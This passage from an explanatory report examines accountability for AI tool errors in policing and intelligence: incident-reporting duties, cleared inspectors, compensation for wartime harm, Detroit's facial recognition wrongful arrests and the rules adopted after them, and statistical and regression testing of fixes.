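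Just culture depends heavily on who judges the conduct. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that this matters more than exactly where the line falls. A manager who set an impossible quota has an interest in calling a skipped check reckless, so a small panel should decide instead. It should include someone from outside the manager's chain of command and someone who does the same job as the analyst. The panel should apply the same test to managers. In the West Midlands Police case, for example, the watchdog's investigation covers a former chief constable as well as a member of staff.

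### What the law requires organisations to report

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duty to report failures. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for policing and border control, must tell national authorities about serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A supplier normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only ten for a death and two for a major infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach. Organisations that use these systems must also report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities, although police forces may withhold sensitive operational data.

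The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for the police, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Separately, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have been required since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

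The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The reporting rules can therefore cover a police tool that scores suspects but not an intelligence service's copy of the same software. The Act does not require the service to tell anyone about a dangerous fault, even if it finds the fault before the police do.

Intelligence Community Directive 505 covers how American intelligence agencies govern AI. Like other such directives, it works through the agencies' own chain of command and gives a person harmed by an error no right to compensation or an explanation. The older National Security Act goes further by requiring the executive to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of any "significant intelligence failure". That requirement would probably cover a disaster, but not a summary tool that misdates one report in 200.

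Voluntary databases fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, and the OECD runs a monitor based on news coverage. Both are useful for learning what kinds of failure have happened elsewhere. They contain very little about secret work, and they can't show how often a tool fails because they omit failures that journalists missed and don't record how many times people used the tool.

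American aviation has a better model. The aviation regulator pays NASA to collect confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA removes the names before sharing them. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. People have a reason to trust the system because the regulator does not collect the reports itself, and the limits on the waiver put just culture into practice. An intelligence community could copy the arrangement on a classified network.

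### Secrecy and cleared inspectors

An agency that reports an error may reveal what it collects, whom it watches or which tool it has bought. Some secrecy is therefore necessary, but it also stops other users of the same tool from learning about its faults.

Suppose ten agencies each run the same model 20,000 times a year, and it has a fault that appears once in 20,000 outputs. Each agency has about a three in four chance of seeing the fault at most once that year, and one that sees it once will probably dismiss it as a one-off. Together, the agencies will see about ten cases, enough for someone to notice that all of them involve, say, dates in the Persian calendar.

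The agencies can share useful warnings about failures without exposing an operation. A warning has to include the model version, the type of input, the error and how someone caught it, but it can leave out the target, the source and even the agency's name.

Unlike the staff of an outside database, inspectors with security clearances can read the full incident files in several agencies, notice when the same fault appears under different names, and send each agency a version without the sensitive details. They can also rerun the failed cases on a secure network and tell legislators how many known faults remain open.

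Britain already has a similar scheme for surveillance. Public authorities must report certain errors to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose inspectors examine the intelligence services as well as the police. The commissioner must tell anyone seriously harmed by an error if disclosure is in the public interest. Published reports have described errors, including mistyped internet addresses that sent police to the wrong homes, without naming the victims. The scheme does not cover AI tools in general, but it shows that an overseer can publish lessons from secret errors.

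Inspectors can find only what agencies record, so agencies first have to keep logs and near-miss reports. Inspectors' independence also needs protection, because an inspector who fears dismissal, like an analyst who fears discipline, has to weigh reporting a failure against the personal risk. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

### Compensation after wartime accidents

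An error can kill civilians without any individual having broken the law. The laws of war do not forbid every civilian death, and a commander who reasonably relied on wrong information may not have violated them. Because states owe reparations only for violations, the victims' families may have no claim against anyone.

Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who blamed the Pentagon and not AI for the error at Minab, has proposed closing this gap with "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Under her proposal, a state would have to make amends for the civilian harm it caused in an armed conflict, even if it had acted lawfully. Ordinary law already treats some dangerous activities this way. A company that blasts rock, for example, generally has to pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. Crootof argues that compensation would help the victims and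 that its cost would give states a reason to prevent accidents.

The proposal would also reduce the pressure to find a culprit. A family would have to show that a strike caused the harm, but not which analyst, program or commander was at fault. Investigators could then ask how the error arose without their findings affecting who gets compensated.

The main objection is that states would have to accept the liability voluntarily, and those that fight most often have the least reason to do so. A state that investigated its strikes carefully would also pay more than one that denied everything. Some critics worry that a rich country would come to treat such payments as a routine expense instead of taking more care.

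These objections are strong against a treaty but weaker against a national scheme. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on payments to civilians harmed by US operations. Officials decide whether to make the payments, which are not an admission of legal liability. A domestic law would be enough to make them an entitlement. The money should come from a central fund, because a unit that paid out of its own budget would have a reason not to count the people it had harmed.

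## Correcting the cause and showing that it worked

Compensation helps the people harmed by an error but does not remove its cause. To prevent similar errors, an organisation needs to correct the cause and then show that the correction worked. Most organisations are better at announcing corrections than at collecting evidence that they worked.

### Six kinds of corrective action

The best corrective actions work even when staff are tired, new or unconvinced. The table starts with those that depend least on memory and goodwill.

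| Action | Example for a face-matching tool | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the use | The force stops searching for shoplifters | Officers ask another force to run the search |
| Block the error by design | The software rejects blurred photographs | Someone sets the threshold too low |
| Require an independent check | A supervisor must find other evidence before an arrest | The supervisor relies on the same photograph |
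| Change staffing or deadlines | Each examiner handles fewer searches | The next budget reverses the change |
| Retrain | Officers take a course on false matches | They forget it or move to another post |
| Remind | Every result carries a printed warning | People stop reading it |

The order is only a guide. A compulsory check achieves little if the checker has two minutes for it, so staffing sometimes has to change first.

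Hospitals use a similar scale, adapted from one at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* calls an action strong if it relies little on changing what people do, and weak if it consists of training or education. One of its examples of a strong action is an electronic form that colleagues can alter only if a doctor of a certain rank authorises them to.

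Managers like retraining and reminders partly because they can order a course without asking the supplier to change the software or the customer to accept a later deadline, and the attendance list is evidence that they acted. The diagnosis also influences the choice of correction, because someone who records the cause as negligence is unlikely to respond by redesigning a form. *The ‘Double Helix’ model of quality monitoring*, a study of a medical laboratory, lists staff negligence or gaps in training as the recorded cause of 11 of 16 faults that came back after correction.

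Weak actions are common, but organisations also take stronger ones. *Experience feedback committees* counted 206 corrective actions in hospital departments. About 34 per cent changed how the department organised its work, 30 per cent wrote or revised a procedure, 22 per cent trained staff and 8 per cent improved a device. Only 26 per cent had a deadline. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* found that most of the proposals and actions in those reports were weak or vague, or lacked a specific step.

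There is much less evidence that strong actions prevent more errors than weak ones. The hospital scale grades an action by its expected effect, so a study that finds mostly weak actions has not measured how often errors returned. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of 11 articles on hospital investigations, found that none had comprehensive data on recurrence. One article reported that similar incidents kept happening despite several investigations. In another, local managers said that 84 per cent of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better and that none had made them worse, but managers tend to rate their own actions generously.

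In the laboratory study, about 14 per cent of the faults found by internal assessors came back, compared with 26 per cent of those found by external assessors, though the difference could be due to chance. The faults that recurred took well over a year to return on average, so a manager who checks after three months may wrongly conclude that a fix has worked.

### Three wrongful arrests in Detroit

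Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017. The software compares a photograph of a suspect, often a still from a security camera, with stored pictures and lists the most similar faces. Three people arrested after false matches later sued the city.

In July 2019 police arrested Michael Oliver on suspicion of snatching a phone and held him for more than two days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* reports that the facial recognition search used a distorted still that did not clearly show the thief's face, and that the detective also relied on an eyewitness. Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the thief's. The city paid him $110,000 in 2024.

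In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for thirty hours over the theft of watches from a shop in 2018. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the ACLU, which represented him, facial recognition software had matched a blurry still with his expired driving licence. Police then showed his photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had not been in the shop and knew the thief only from the same video, so she was repeating the software's comparison.

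Both men sued the same detective, so the errors could have looked like one officer's carelessness. But Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 involved a different detective and happened under a written policy. The most detailed account of her arrest is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

A man had reported a carjacking and described a woman who seemed to be an accomplice. A petrol station camera had filmed her in a hat that hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates, an examiner narrowed them to Woodruff, a colleague reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The next day the victim picked Woodruff from a photo line-up, and a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the arrest warrant.

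When the detective saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that police had arrested the wrong person. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the woman filmed less than three weeks earlier was not. The detective told her superior and a magistrate, but neither cancelled the warrant. Police released Woodruff that evening, and she went to a hospital, which treated her for contractions. The court dismissed the charges in March.

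Counting the victim, seven people besides the detective had endorsed the identification. Woodruff's lawyers argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have disproved it. Police also had a lead independent of the software. A man they caught driving the stolen car had said the woman was a Facebook friend of his called Trinidad.

### How the line-up repeated the error

A line-up is a poor check on a facial recognition match because both test whether two people look alike. The software searches a large collection for the face most like the offender's. If the offender is not in the collection, every match is wrong, but the best one may still look very like the offender. If police then put that person in a line-up with five others chosen only to fit a general description, a witness will tend to pick the lookalike.

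A witness line-up can add little when facial recognition produced the suspect, because an innocent suspect is likely to resemble the offender. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 facial recognition leads are right, and that witnesses pick the real offender 60 per cent of the time and an innocent lookalike 40 per cent of the time. They will confirm 30 correct leads and 20 false ones, so two in five confirmed leads will be wrong. If the innocent suspects had come to police attention for reasons unrelated to their faces, witnesses might pick only 10 per cent of them. They would then confirm 30 correct leads and 5 false ones, so only one in seven confirmed leads would be wrong.

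The ACLU made the argument about lookalikes to the court in Woodruff's case. The judge took it seriously but did not rule on it, because Woodruff's own lawyers had declined to adopt it, and her claims failed on other grounds.

### The rules adopted after each case

The city's Board of Police Commissioners approved the first policy on facial recognition in 2019. The search in Williams's case predated the policy, but police arrested him after it was approved. WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition* quotes a police statement that implies the policy followed his arrest, but the dates do not support this. A new rule does not correct earlier results unless someone goes back to check them.

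After Woodruff sued in August 2023, Police Chief James White blamed "very poor" police work and announced stricter rules (Insurance Journal, 2023). Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* adds that the department defended the software and attributed the problem to the line-up. The table compares each rule with the facts of the Woodruff case.

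| Date | Rule | Would it have prevented Woodruff's arrest? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A match is only a lead, and an analyst and a supervisor must verify it | No. Staff verified the match, and the line-up supplied the second piece of evidence |
| August 2023 | No image produced by facial recognition may appear in a line-up | Not by itself. The line-up used a different photograph, from 2015 |
| August 2023 | Two captains must review the warrant | Perhaps, but one captain had already approved it |
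| August 2023 | Police need other evidence of means, ability and opportunity | Probably, if reviewers did not count the line-up |
| 2024 | A supervisor must find independent, reliable evidence before any photo line-up | Probably, because nothing but the match pointed to her |

The last rule comes from the settlement of Williams's lawsuit, reproduced in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The settlement combines strong and weak actions. Detectives may not use the software on video or for lesser crimes, and examiners must reject unsuitable images and requests from untrained officers. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign each lead. A match plus a line-up is no longer enough for an arrest, which also needs written approval from two commanders. The officer who runs the line-up must not know which person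 is the suspect. The settlement also requires training and a printed warning on every lead.

The settlement usefully guards against later drift by letting the court enforce it for four years and barring the department from proposing to weaken the new safeguards during that time. Less sensibly, the policy classes any violation as major misconduct punishable by dismissal, which gives an officer who makes an honest mistake a strong reason to hide it.

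The department also had to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Where auditors found no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The audit covers the old results that the 2019 policy did not address.

### What has changed since the settlement

Detroit's police now rarely use facial recognition software. The local news site BridgeDetroit reported in 2026 that they ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, down from about 100 in 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists no searches and no violations from 1 January to 15 February 2026.

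The remaining searches also produce fewer leads. In 2020, 60 per cent of 115 requests yielded a possible match, but only one of the nine searches in 2025 did. If the rate were still 60 per cent, nine searches would yield one or fewer matches by chance about four times in a thousand. Examiners have probably become stricter, although the images may also have been worse.

These figures show that the settlement succeeded in reducing the number of people at risk, but not that each search is now safer. If one search in 100 used to end in a wrongful arrest, there would be a 91 per cent chance of seeing none in nine searches even if the new checks did nothing. Using the tool less, the strongest action in the ranking, may account for most of the improvement.

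The evidence that would settle the question is missing. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had completed the audit but could not immediately supply a summary. It also said that it keeps no figures on how many searches lead to arrests or convictions. Court records cannot replace this evidence. Prosecutors said they dropped Woodruff's case because the victim did not appear, so a count of cases dropped for mistaken identity would have missed hers.

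### The same error in other cities

The ACLU knows of at least 14 people in the United States who were wrongly arrested after police relied on false matches. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* notes that in several cases police went straight from the match to a line-up, as in Detroit.

New cases kept emerging in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). She was accused of bank thefts in North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she spent six months in detention and is suing for $10 million. A Florida man also blamed facial recognition for his arrest (CBS News, *Florida man blames wrongful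 arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, 2026).

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" cannot justify an arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the department's own policy already treated face recognition matches only as leads. The ruling concerns a match with no supporting evidence, so it leaves open whether a match and a line-up together are enough, which was the problem in Detroit.

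Florence's officers allegedly ignored their department's policy, and other departments have had the same problem. A Washington Post investigation found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people on facial recognition matches without independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules, according to the reporters' summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. The reporters identified 75 departments that used the software, of which 40 shared records, and 23 of those gave enough detail to judge, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. These departments were not a random sample, so 15 out of 23 cannot serve as a national rate, but it is a high proportion and shows that a written policy is a weak safeguard.

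### Rules about actions and rules about judgements

After an incident, the easiest rule to write is one that forbids whatever someone did. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that people learn from such rules to avoid one action, but not to recognise the next case. They recommend naming the judgement that went wrong. In their example, a customer wants to know how much a refund will be, but the agent keeps expressing sympathy and the customer gets angrier. The agent misjudged what the customer needed, so agents should find that out first. A manager might instead conclude that agents should show less sympathy.

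An organisation can compare a case where a rule worked with a similar one where it failed, and look for the one fact that made the difference. It then turns that fact into a question that staff or software must answer before acting. If the software cannot answer it reliably, the case goes to a person, who knows which question to answer. This is more useful than an instruction to refer "complex cases".

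Detroit's 2023 rule forbids police from using certain images in line-ups, but they could obey it by using another photograph of the same person. The 2024 rule makes a supervisor ask what links this person to the crime apart from looking like the offender. That question also covers situations the people who wrote it may not have had in mind, such as an officer recognising a face on a video.

Li and Zhao offer almost no evidence that their method works. They ran no trial with people or AI systems. Their only computer check confirms that, as a matter of logic, a rule that records only whether its normal condition holds cannot distinguish a known exception from a case that is missing a vital fact. They present the rest as hypotheses, including the prediction that novices will handle new cases better if they learn which judgement failed. They also accept that analysts may disagree about which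 fact mattered. Detroit fits their argument but does not test it, because it is only one city and it changed many rules at once.

Rules about actions have advantages too. An auditor can quickly check whether a line-up included a forbidden photograph, but may have to argue at length about whether evidence was "independent". A busy supervisor can also answer a question about judgement with a stock phrase. It is sensible to ban the few actions that are always wrong and require a written answer to the question for everything else.

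### How many clean cases a fix needs

A few weeks without an error are weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose a type of error occurred in 1 per cent of cases before the fix. If the fix changed nothing, the chance that *n* independent cases will all pass without the error is 0.99^*n*, which is 37 per cent for 100 cases.

| Cases without the error | Chance of this result if the rate is still 1% | Highest rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
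|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

By the rule of three, the organisation needs about 600 cases without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is now below 0.5 per cent.

If one error turns up in the 600 cases, the plausible limit rises to about 0.8 per cent. The team would then need about 950 cases in total, with no second error, to support the original claim. It should decide before the test whether to allow that extension.

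A good fix can also fail this test. If the true error rate has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, 600 cases will still contain at least one error about 70 per cent of the time, so a single error does not prove that the fix was useless. The manager should compare the number of errors with the six expected at the old rate, and keep tracking the rate on a control chart.

Li and Zhao use the same formula to estimate how likely the next case is to reveal a factor that the rules have missed. They warn that the formula fails if, among other things, people stop reporting failures. This is a particular problem after an incident, because reports fall both when a fix works and when staff are afraid to report. Detroit's record of no violations could have either explanation.

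Some tools are used too rarely to produce enough cases. At nine searches a year, Detroit would need 67 years to reach 600. It can test the supervisors' check much sooner by preparing 60 realistic files in which the only evidence is a match and a line-up. It would mix these with files that contain good independent evidence, because otherwise a supervisor who refused everything would get a perfect score. If supervisors refuse all 60 of the weak files, their failure rate is plausibly no higher than about 5 per cent.

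### Regression tests from past incidents

A regression test is a case that once went wrong, which the organisation reruns after every change to check that the error has not come back. Software engineers use such tests routinely. An analytic unit can build them from its incident reviews, and the tests should cover the staff's procedure as well as the program.

| Past error | Test | Correct result |
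|---|---|---|
| A deleted name stayed on a force's copy of a watchlist | Delete a dummy name from the national list | The name is gone from the copy the next morning |
| A correction never reached the target database | File a correction to a dummy record | Every connected tool shows it |
| Copilot invented a football match | Ask about a club's last match in a country where it has never played | The tool reports that it found none |
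| A witness confirmed a false facial match | Submit a file with a match and a line-up but no other evidence | The supervisor refuses the warrant request |

Each incident should produce a group of tests, because a supplier can easily repair one example without repairing the fault. For the watchlist, the group might include a deletion on a public holiday, two people with the same name, and a name that the agency deletes and later restores. The unit should run each test several times on a language model, because its answers vary. It should also withhold some versions of the tests from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the model to pass them.

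Passing every regression test shows that the tool handles those cases, but not how often it fails in ordinary work. The unit still needs a fresh random sample of that work to estimate the failure rate.

### Errors that have moved elsewhere

A fix can move errors to where nobody counts them. If a police force restricts its own software, detectives may ask another agency to run the search. Detroit's police can still request searches from the Michigan State Police. Detroit's police told BridgeDetroit that their reports include those requests, but when the site asked the state police for the numbers, the state police billed it $1,000.

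The error may also continue without the software. LaDonna Crutchfield, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2024, says officers told her she looked like a woman in a video. She blames facial recognition, but the city denies that it played any part in her arrest, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*. If she is right about what the officers said and the city is right about the software, a person may have mistaken her for someone who looked like her, as facial recognition software can.

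The organisation should count the harm as well as the tool's errors. A police force, for example, would count all arrests of the wrong person, whatever the cause. It should also look at searches by other agencies, the use of unapproved tools, and the kinds of cases the tool used to help solve. A fix that makes examiners reject every lead would end false matches, but examiners would also reject the correct ones.

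### Resuming or withdrawing a tool

When an organisation suspends a tool, as West Midlands Police did with Copilot, it should write down at once what would end the suspension. Otherwise the tool tends to return when the publicity fades or a deadline approaches. Detroit's policy suspends searches for any outside agency that breaks the rules until the agency complies, which is a start, but a promise to comply is not evidence. Reasonable conditions for resuming are:

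1. Reviewers have found the cause. If they cannot, a block prevents the harm whatever the cause was.
2. The corrective action is in service, and a named person is responsible for keeping it there.
3. The tool and its users pass the regression tests, and a fresh sample meets a limit that the testers set beforehand.
4. The senior officer responsible for the tool approves its return in writing, on the advice of someone who does not need the tool to meet a target.

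The tool should return to one team first, with a person checking every output. The officer can reduce the checking once there have been enough cases without errors.

Permanent withdrawal is the better choice if the same serious error returns after a strong corrective action, or if no independent check exists for outputs that could put someone in prison. It also makes sense when proper checking takes more time than the tool saves. Suspension has drawbacks too, such as crimes taking longer to solve, so the officer should set a date for the decision instead of leaving the tool switched off indefinitely.

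The tool's matches, summaries and scores stay in case files after it is withdrawn. Staff may act on such outputs months after the tool produced them, as Detroit police did when they arrested Williams. Someone has to trace the outputs, mark them as unverified and check them, starting with those that could still lead to an arrest.
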